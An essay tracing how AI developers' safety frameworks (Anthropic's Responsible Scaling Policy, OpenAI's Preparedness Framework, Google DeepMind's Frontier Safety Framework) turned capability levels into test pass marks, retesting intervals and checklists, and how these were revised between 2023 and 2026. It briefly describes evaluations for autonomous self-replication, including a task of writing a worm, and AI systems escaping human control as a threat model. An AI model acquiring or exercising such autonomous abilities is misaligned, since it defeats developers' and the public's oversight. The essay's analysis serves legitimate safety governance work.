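# How general risk levels in AI safety frameworks become fixed thresholds, dates and checklists

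## What capability levels are and how they are made specific

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Frameworks are still mostly voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

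A typical framework has an ordered scale of levels, each usually defined by a sentence of ordinary English about what a model can do. Somebody then has to decide whether a particular model, due for release in a few weeks, fits that sentence. The sentence alone rarely settles the question, so the people who apply it use something they can check, such as a test score, a calendar date or a list of controls. This conversion is usually called operationalisation. Developers have been operationalising their levels since 2023, and have sometimes reversed the conversion.

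### The parts of a framework

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reduces these documents to two steps. The developer states in advance what would make it too dangerous to continue without further protection, and commits to add that protection or stop. These steps depend on several components. The threat model describes who might do harm with a model, how they might do it, and what currently hinders them. The capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer uses evaluations to test whether the model has that ability. The required safeguards protect against misuse, theft of the model, or harmful action by the model itself.

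Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in February 2026, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold. They then shared the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. The company invited comments from outsiders but gave them no vote.

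An if-then commitment ties safeguards to a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready. The appeal is partly political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as sceptics who never expect them and think it will require little more than some testing. Karnofsky concedes that harms which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate in this way.

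### Why the levels describe capability

A developer that wants to limit risk could state how much risk it will accept, as other industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A similar threshold for AI would limit how many percentage points could be added to the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage, but nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably.

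Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is easier to test than how much harm it will cause. But capability is an imperfect guide to harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can forecast before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is easier to measure than risk or capability, but it is the poorest guide to harm of the three, because better data, new designs and more efficient methods can all raise a model's abilities without more compute. For that reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats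 compute as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

Koessler and colleagues propose using compute to identify which models to examine, capability thresholds to determine when safeguards are needed, and an agreed limit on risk to help set those capability thresholds. A company that fixes its acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting more, but it will have a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to catastrophe, not how likely this was, which can make thresholds too strict. The terminology can be confusing, as OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" to mean capability thresholds.

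So a level in a framework already stands at one remove from the thing people fear, before anyone has written a test.

### One threshold, from words to a pass mark

Few people have the expertise to make chemical or biological weapons, and few of those would want to. The threshold for these weapons, for example, addresses the fear that a model could give expert advice to anyone who asked, and so increase the number of people able to make them.

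Anthropic's 2025 policy set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them. (The wording then covered radiological and nuclear weapons too.) It gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. This defines the person fairly well but hardly defines the help, since it leaves open how much is significant and whether to compare it with a search engine, a good textbook or something else. Karnofsky had the same difficulty with his own version, in which the adviser gives a malicious actor a "substantial chance" of success. He suggests in a footnote that this means more than 10 percent, and in another he describes the actor as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. These details are hedged, but they are the parts of the definition that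 two readers could apply in the same way.

The ideal test would give ordinary people the model, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use proxy tests, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the capability. They might give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn where advice makes the most difference. They might also ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is quick and cheap and was the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote.

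Answering the question set is easier than guiding a novice through a long practical project, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. A model that does well may or may not be one, so the test can only be used to rule the capability out.

In an invented example, a developer writes 100 questions, finds that specialists average 70, and decides that any model scoring 60 or more will get stronger safeguards. Model A scores 55 and is released with the ordinary safeguards. But the testers asked each question only once, in plain form, and a determined user who gave the model search tools and picked the best of several attempts would get 75. Model B scores 66, which triggers months of security work, but its training data included many of the questions, and it scores only 45 on newly written ones.

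The mark wrongly clears A and wrongly catches B. Moving it would not help, because A is more dangerous but has the lower score, so any mark low enough to catch A would also catch B. Better testing would help. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance. For this purpose, Anthropic committed to test versions of its models without safety training and to allow for the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could use. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Preventing contamination requires a different step, which is keeping test questions off the public web.

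A developer can also decide in advance which mistake it would rather make. It can leave a buffer by setting the threshold well below the level that would cause real worry, or it can shift the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Both methods make the developer less likely to release a dangerous model, but more likely to spend months on precautions for a safe one. By 2025, several companies were adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out a dangerous capability.

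### Numbers, checklists, dates and promises

The pass mark, a number, is the most obvious form a general level takes when someone makes it specific. The other steps in the chain produce other forms.

The 2025 policy required the "ASL-3" standards for any model that crossed the weapons threshold. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a term Anthropic has used since October 2024 for sets of safeguards. The standards turned the general aim of keeping risk acceptable into a checklist. The deployment standard had seven numbered criteria, including layered defences, attempts by testers to break those defences, and rapid repair of any breach. The security standard had four criteria, one of which was divided into five items. In one of those items, Anthropic said it expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security or closely related work.

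The next step was to set a date for retesting, because models change and tests become outdated. Anthropic promised to repeat its full testing whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full, and gave that phrase two meanings. One was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms. A model meets this condition if its performance has improved as much as it would have with four times the training compute. The other was six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. Anthropic said it measured these improvements in months because it had no measure of how much they added.

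Deadlines are easy to check, but missing one does not always mean the evaluation was worse. The first version of Anthropic's policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, meant to catch dangerous models in time. In 2024 Anthropic overran it by three days and listed this among the places where it had missed the letter of its policy. By its own account, the extra days had produced better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

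The remaining form is a promise that readers take to be binding. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training" if a model still in training matched one that needed the ASL-3 security standard and the standard was not yet in place. Nobody outside the company could enforce this. The company could amend the document, and its Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for judgement calls about its meaning. Still, "we will pause" reads as a firm commitment, and employees, competitors and legislators may plan around it. Some drafters foresaw this problem. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would release the developer if a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models. Readers who forget such a clause will still think the commitment is firmer than it is.

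### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long argued over when to fix the content of a law in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

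Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the same contrast to AI regulation, calling standards "principles". A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. The rule gives certainty and is easy to enforce. It also goes out of date quickly, encourages box-ticking, and tends to catch harmless conduct, as with model B, while missing some that is harmful, as with model A. At worst, people game it, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. A principle adapts better and leaves room for new safety methods, but it is harder to enforce and can be applied arbitrarily. Anthropic took its levels from a rule-based system, the American biosafety levels for laboratories, which specify containment measures down to where handwashing sinks should be. The biologists who wrote those rules had a good idea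 of what they were containing, while AI developers in 2023 knew much less about the risks they faced.

Kaplow also separates when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a framework can be long without being fixed. The six-month interval is a short rule. The ASL-3 checklist is long and detailed, but much of it consists of standards. One item requires the company to "make a compelling case" that it has mapped the threats well enough, another requires it to review the system's performance "on a reasonable cadence", and a footnote explicitly leaves open the hours, access and pass-fail criteria for attempts to break the defences.

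In law, a judge or regulator normally decides what a standard means. More awkwardly, developers under a voluntary framework decide this for themselves, often with a finished model waiting. Schuett and colleagues did recommend starting with principles, because the risks were poorly understood and developers were best placed to devise safety practices. But they also recommended close oversight by regulators and third parties, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and they expected more rules over time. The early frameworks had the principles without much of the oversight. Pistillo records critics' complaints that reasonable observers could disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. Few of the phrases above would pass the test the British government had proposed, which was that several observers with the same information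 should agree on whether a model has met the threshold.

Levels can also become less specific. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the details had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers have moved in both directions within three years, and some of their revisions are hard to classify as more or less specific. Anthropic's 2026 wording of the weapons threshold, as restated on the web page *CB Threat Models*, leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and limits the rest to those "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This threshold is narrower than the 2025 one, but a tester still has to judge whether a model can "significantly help", and now also what counts as serious potential.

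## The first frameworks and their numbers, 2023 to 2024

The idea behind the first frameworks came largely from METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, METR proposed that each developer work out which capabilities its current protections could handle and state in advance when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wrote that this requires a company to move "from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments".

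METR's outline already contained the thresholds, safeguards and tests that later frameworks share. METR also asked developers to state whether they were prepared to pause if the protections were not ready, to give outsiders a way to check that they kept their commitments, and to avoid changing those commitments in a rushed or opaque way.

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, and that regulators could later use the tests and hire the people who had run them. It did not think voluntary commitments would be enough, and in October it edited the page to say so more clearly, after readers worried that people would treat the policies as a substitute for regulation.

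METR also acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risk was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building measures that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. It was therefore asking for specific commitments before anyone knew whether the tests could support them. The first numbers were bound to be guesses, but asking early was probably still worthwhile because better tests might have been years away.

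### Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic, which METR had advised, published its policy a week before METR's page appeared. Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels. ASL-1 was for models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's own Claude 2. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

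These definitions are general, but the testing rules around them contained a good many figures.

| Figure in version 1.0 | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Fourfold rise in effective compute | Retesting, including in the middle of training, so that a model could not grow far past a threshold between tests |
| Three months | Retesting to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools, which need no new training run |
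| Sixfold buffer | Making the tests trigger well before the level of real concern |
| 1 percent of total training cost | Deciding how much extra work on a model still counts as bringing out an ability it already has |
| Five tasks, each taking an expert 2 to 8 hours | A placeholder test for early signs of autonomous replication |
| One success in ten tries, on at least half the tasks | The pass mark for that test |
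| About $1,000 per attempt | A spending limit, roughly the price of a human expert for eight hours |

In the 2023 text, the 1 percent figure is part of the definition of an ASL-3 model, although Anthropic later described it as compute for elicitation. A model qualified if someone could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of what the model had cost to train. Anthropic was concerned that thieves could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing requests. That retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so teaching a model to refuse could not keep it out of ASL-3.

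The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer worked together. Suppose a model scores just below the mark that triggers ASL-3. If Anthropic has set the mark correctly, a model at the level of real concern would need at least six times as much effective compute. The next test comes at four times. By then the model has passed the mark, but reaching the dangerous level would still take at least 1.5 times as much effective compute (6 ÷ 4), which leaves some room for training to continue while the testers finish. That room depends on the sixfold estimate being right. If the real distance is threefold, the model passes the dangerous level before the next test, and the company finds out afterwards. Test scores don't show the real distance, so someone has to predict how abilities will grow with compute in a range where no model exists yet.

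The autonomy test was the closest thing in the document to a real pass mark. One task was to write a simple worm that would spread to undefended machines on a test network, and another was to add a feature to a common piece of web software. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with a 10 percent success rate could easily be improved. This makes the test easy to trigger, which is the right way for a warning sign to err. If each try is independent, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), and about a 77 percent chance of passing three or more of the five tasks.

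The misuse half of ASL-3 had no such numerical threshold and was defined only in words, although biological weapons were Anthropic's first area of effort. The company had set numbers for months, compute and completed tasks, but it was still working out with outside experts what to measure for misuse. It wrote that people disagreed about every part of the problem, from the threat models to how large an increase in risk would matter.

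Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on, though it later dropped this promise. It did not try to define every level at once because definitions written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It also promised that if a test triggered and the security for the next level was not ready, it would pause training while it analysed the model. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, but it had to update the policy before training resumed, and its board had to approve updates.

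### OpenAI's blanks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each category had four levels, called Low, Medium, High and Critical. In the weapons category, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and a Medium model gave meaningful help to experts. A High model could give that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A Critical model could give enough help to anyone, or could enable an expert to create something as dangerous as the worst known biological agents.

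OpenAI would give every model two scores in each category, one before safeguards and one after. The score before safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI would guard the model against theft. The company could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. It would record the scores on a scorecard and keep it up to date. "We really need to have science," its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

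The release rule was about as firm as a rule in a voluntary document can be, but OpenAI's sample scorecard fixed only a few results, at zero, and left most of the numbers blank. For example, a model would be Low in cybersecurity if it did significantly worse than people on a set of hard questions, "X% vs Y%". The scorecard also included some inventive tests, such as whether a model could persuade employees to run code with a hidden flaw. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

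OpenAI would retest whenever effective compute more than doubled, a tighter interval than Anthropic's fourfold one, but it set no calendar interval and no buffer. A model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it sped up attackers' key tasks by, for example, more than a factor of two.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' commitments, pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023) that OpenAI claimed to be adopting the framework that day, although every test in it was only illustrative and the scorecard did not yet exist. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was warmer in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023), finding that the document exceeded expectations. But Mowshowitz also thought it was very vague in places, set Critical thresholds that seemed too high, and depended on the company honouring its spirit.

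That last point seems right, because if OpenAI filled in X after seeing a model's results, it could obey the release rule and still release almost anything. The people who could prevent this were mostly inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence, but the chief executive or a delegate would decide and could do so without the group. The board could reverse the decision. Outside auditors would check the scorecard at intervals the advisory group set. The safeguards were also flexible, since OpenAI noted that limiting release to trusted parties might be enough to lower a score.

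OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule unchanged in an update for the Paris AI summit that February, two months before a second version of the framework replaced it.

### How much risk is too much?

Neither company had stated how much risk it would accept. In the autumn of 2023, critics who knew the safety standards of other industries made this their main objection to Anthropic's policy and to METR's whole idea. They argued that without a limit like those in nuclear regulation, a company could interpret "unlikely" however it liked, and nobody could prove that it had broken its word. They also argued that passing the tests would not make a model safe. For instance, Anthropic's security for ASL-3 models aimed to make theft by a state expensive, but Anthropic did not estimate how often a state might steal a model anyway or what would follow.

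The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to supply the missing number in its report *Responsible Scaling*. It compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and recommended "verifiable risk thresholds" based on what other industries tolerate. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum suggested in the literature was between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year. IAPS tentatively proposed that a company pick a figure in this range for ASL-4 and set ASL-3 a hundred times lower. A company that chose one in 10,000 for ASL-4 would move a model to ASL-3 once the yearly chance of such an event passed one in a million. IAPS applied these limits to the risk before safeguards and suspected that Anthropic's existing thresholds exceeded them.

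These figures seem unusable. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of a number would decide nearly every case before testing began. Koessler and colleagues also found that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI, which means nobody could verify whether a model had crossed the threshold. IAPS's smaller requests were more workable because they needed no estimates. It asked for separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, a duty to alert the government when a model reached a given level, and outside scrutiny of both the tests and their results.

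Defenders of the policies did not claim to know the level of risk either. They argued that developers could already run concrete tests for dangerous capabilities, but nobody had one for safety. In their view, a company could therefore rely on capability tests while a model plainly lacked the dangerous ability, and should admit that it would need something better after that. They also asked what the alternative was, since every hopeful plan for AI assumed that some unsolved problem would be solved.

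Unlike the risk managers, some critics worried that the demand for concrete commitments would push companies to measure whatever was easy to measure, and that the growing number of test results would make everyone feel better informed than they were. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but a dangerous model may pass if the test checks for the wrong thing. One suggestion was that companies also promise to train a model only if a board of cautious outsiders agreed it was a good idea, so that passing a list of tests would never be enough. No developer adopted this in 2023.

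Anthropic's first year under its policy gave more support to the worry about false precision than to the demand for more numbers.

### Four departures in the first year

In 2024, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy's main goal as turning high-level safety concepts into practical guidelines for fast-moving organisations. That October, the company reviewed its compliance with the policy and found four places where it had not met the letter of it. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

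The three-day overrun in testing was the most trivial of these. The old wording set a deadline for finishing the tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long thorough testing will take.

Anthropic had replaced the five placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, without updating the policy. It blamed an ambiguity in the policy, whose main text defined ASL-3 autonomy as 50 percent success on the tasks in the appendix, while the appendix called those tasks examples and placeholders. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) at first accused the company of quietly turning its ASL-3 threshold into a mere "yellow line", an internal term for an early warning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied in the comments that the difference was only in terminology. The company used "yellow line" for the score beyond which it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the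 real threshold.

Another reader then checked the documents and found that the real threshold was success on a whole class of tasks like these, of which the five were a sample. On that reading, Anthropic had not changed its policy, and Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation. But the reader also found that the five tasks made a poor early warning, because they were no easier than the threshold itself. The sample was also small, so a model that could pass 60 percent of all such tasks would have nearly a one-in-three chance of passing two or fewer of the five.

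The missing elicitation techniques look more serious, because without them the tests might not have caught a dangerous model. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, and quoted the company's report on Claude 3, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy replied that both statements were true in a sense, because the testers had missed a good deal but the model was so far below the thresholds that it hardly mattered. Stein-Perlman agreed that better testing would probably not have changed the result. This defence depends on the model being far below the thresholds, so it gets weaker as new models become more capable.

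Finally, Anthropic could not establish the sixfold buffer. In one domain it had not designed its tests to do so and had only ever hoped for the 1.5 margin. It conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough guesses.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. It had already begun to track the gaps in elicitation, and it changed the rule for the other three problems.

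### Version 2.0

The new policy took effect on 15 October 2024, and Anthropic explained each change in a changelog. The easiest change to defend is the new meaning of ASL, which cleared up a real confusion and had very few drawbacks. The term had referred both to sets of safeguards and to the models that needed them. Anthropic now used it only for safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds, explaining that this let it match the safeguards to the capability. For example, a model that could automate AI research would need stronger protection against theft but not necessarily stronger controls on users.

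Dropping the sixfold buffer also corrected an error. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer, as its own review had just shown. Testers would instead make informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round. Anthropic dropped the 1 percent figure at the same time, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. Testers would now match the effort they expected from a realistic attacker, with a few basic kinds of fine-tuning as a minimum. This is closer to the purpose of the 1 percent figure, although outsiders can no longer check the effort against a budget.

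But Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval, which it had originally chosen to fit inside the buffer. With the buffer gone, the policy contained no explanation of why a fourfold interval was safe. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer was allowed, but not required, to limit further training to less than fourfold.

The change from three months to six makes this worse, though Anthropic's wish to spare its testers from rushing is reasonable. In version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after training add a factor of three per year, or about 1.32 in three months and 1.73 in six. Suppose that a model has gained almost fourfold from training, which the new policy measured separately, and almost a full interval's worth of later improvements. On the old schedule the total is about 4 × 1.32 = 5.3, just inside the old sixfold buffer. On the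 new one it is about 4 × 1.73 = 6.9, which is outside it. The estimate is loose and the buffer was never firm, so this doesn't prove that six months was too long, but it suggests that the shorter interval had some value for safety.

Six months was not quite a deadline either, because Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary check of whether six months had passed and begin the full tests only after that. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company could check at five and a half months and again at seven and a half, and so overrun without breaking the wording. He accepted that Anthropic did not intend this, but complained that he could no longer write down exactly what the company had committed to.

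Replacing the prespecified tests was the most important change. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both are good reasons, and the new approach is more demanding in one respect, since a model that nobody could show to be safe would now get the stronger safeguards. But the change removed the board's approval as a check and left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A company under pressure to release a model can also persuade itself with an argument more easily than it can dispute a test score. Anthropic went further in this direction in February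 2026, when it based its recommendations for the industry on such arguments instead of AI Safety Levels.

Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. Previously, a model that reached it automatically required ASL-3 safeguards. Now Anthropic would test the model further, aim to have the ASL-3 security standard in place or nearly so, and publish an update. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly so that it would have one while it learned more, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level called for ASL-3. It may well have been right, since a model that can do an afternoon's software engineering is some way from surviving on its own. But autonomy had been the only dangerous capability in the policy with a numerical pass mark, and Anthropic relaxed the consequence of reaching it before any of its models had done so.

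A much higher threshold for AI research replaced it. A model would cross the new threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic quantified this acceleration as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold per year between 2018 and 2024, through larger training runs (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements after training (3-fold). Two years of such progress in one year would be 35<sup>2</sup>, or roughly a thousandfold. Stein-Perlman noted that nobody can observe effective compute directly, and that a company that waited to see a thousandfold year would by then be moving faster still. Anthropic had partly allowed for the second problem by counting projected growth as well as observed growth.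 Version 2.0 therefore still included a numerical threshold, but it was further off and harder to measure than the one it replaced.

Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 safeguard requirements from a list of controls to outcomes. Version 1.0 had called for world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" trying to break the defences on each topic, for logs to be kept for at least 30 days, and for repairs within, for example, half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but it could choose which safeguards to use. The company wanted to be able to adapt them as it learned more.

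Many of the details remained, but in a weaker form. Alongside the policy, Anthropic published long descriptions of the controls it planned, including fake model weights to bait intruders, but labelled them non-binding. Anthropic committed to little with the one new figure in the security standard, 5 to 10 percent of staff, because it had already put its share at around 8 percent that May.

Stein-Perlman first called the new security standard too vague to feel good about. Another commenter answered that it was more specific where it mattered. It listed which attackers the company had to keep out, whereas version 1.0 had referred mostly to "non-state attackers", and it gave more detail on how the company should test its defences. Stein-Perlman changed his mind and concluded that nobody yet knew which protections would work best, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste effort.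 This seems right about the list of controls. The testing interval and the board's approval are a different matter, because there the old rule had limited the company's discretion.

Some of the loosening was less visible. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to pause training if a model triggered a test before the next level's security was ready. Version 2.0 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that they judged equally good, and moved the pause later in the sequence. The escape clause also became broader. Anthropic had first reserved it for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and had promised to consult the government. The new version allowed its use if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge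 the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to act. METR had suggested something similar, but wanted any developer using such a clause to state outright that its scaling was no longer safe.

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer. He also agreed that the deployment standard and the thresholds for autonomy and AI research had become weaker, but said that the security standard had not and the weapons threshold mostly had not. He added that the old policy had never been as precise as people remembered.

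He also thought that a policy based on outcomes and arguments needs strong outside auditors, since someone other than the company has to judge the arguments. Anthropic did add some outside checks, promising to tell the American government when a model needed more than the ASL-2 safeguards and to commission an independent review about once a year. The reviewers would examine whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether it had reached the right conclusions.

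## The Seoul deadline and the frameworks written for it, 2024 to 2026

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would state the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate protection, and what it would do to stay within them. In the most extreme case, according to the UK government's press release, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

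The promise to stop was clear, but each company chose its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep the promise without changing anything by setting a threshold far above what its models could do. The publication date was the only part of the promise that outsiders could easily check.

### Who met the date

By Stein-Perlman's count, about half of the companies had published something by the week of the Paris summit, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but not NVIDIA. In March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve policies, and IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. METR's December edition again covered twelve policies, now including NVIDIA's, and by then twenty companies had signed the commitments. It seems that the deadline led several companies to publish frameworks within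 a few weeks, and that very few others did so afterwards.

METR also found that all twelve frameworks described protections for released models, some form of oversight, and a way to update the document. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven committed to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing.

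The three companies without capability thresholds were Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Cohere, for example, concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. All three could still argue that they had kept their promise, because the Seoul commitments concerned thresholds of risk, and a company can describe a risk without describing a capability.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

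Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* four days before the Seoul announcement, and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. The company called its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To write one, it identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Version 1.0 had seven CCLs, covering autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. One of the two in biology described a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", which, like Anthropic's "significantly help", leaves open how much help counts as significant.

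Google DeepMind planned proxy tests, called early-warning evaluations, for these abilities. Each set of tests would have a "pass" condition, and a model that met it might reach the CCL before the next round. The company was "aiming" to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would design the tests so that a model passed them before it came within one such interval of the CCL.

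These numbers leave no safety margin. A model that just fails to set off the warning is slightly more than sixfold below the CCL in effective compute. The next test comes after a sixfold rise, when the model has almost reached the CCL. Under Anthropic's original figures, a model that just missed the warning would still have needed 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold when it was next tested. If Google DeepMind's model also gained nearly three months of fine-tuning between tests, it could pass the CCL before the next one.

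The company revised the framework three times in the next two years, and the sixfold and three-month figures did not survive the first revision.

| Version | When to test again | First threshold for AI research | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Could significantly speed up research if widely used, for example tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Put development or release on hold, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests |
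| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after an exceptional jump in capability | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | The response "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | When a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Has sped up AI progress substantially from "historical rates" | No outside release until a governance body accepts the safety case |
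| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, if the improvement could also undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable | Unchanged | No outside release until a governance body accepts the remaining risk |

(A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risks of a model are acceptably low.)

Google DeepMind gave no reason in version 2.0 for dropping the intervals. It gave the pass condition a less confusing name, "alert threshold", and said it might test more often if its safety buffer no longer looked adequate. The new approach could be stricter, since a company that updates its models every month may test them more than four times a year. But outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind has tested often enough, because it decides what counts as regular and, since version 3.0, what counts as a material improvement.

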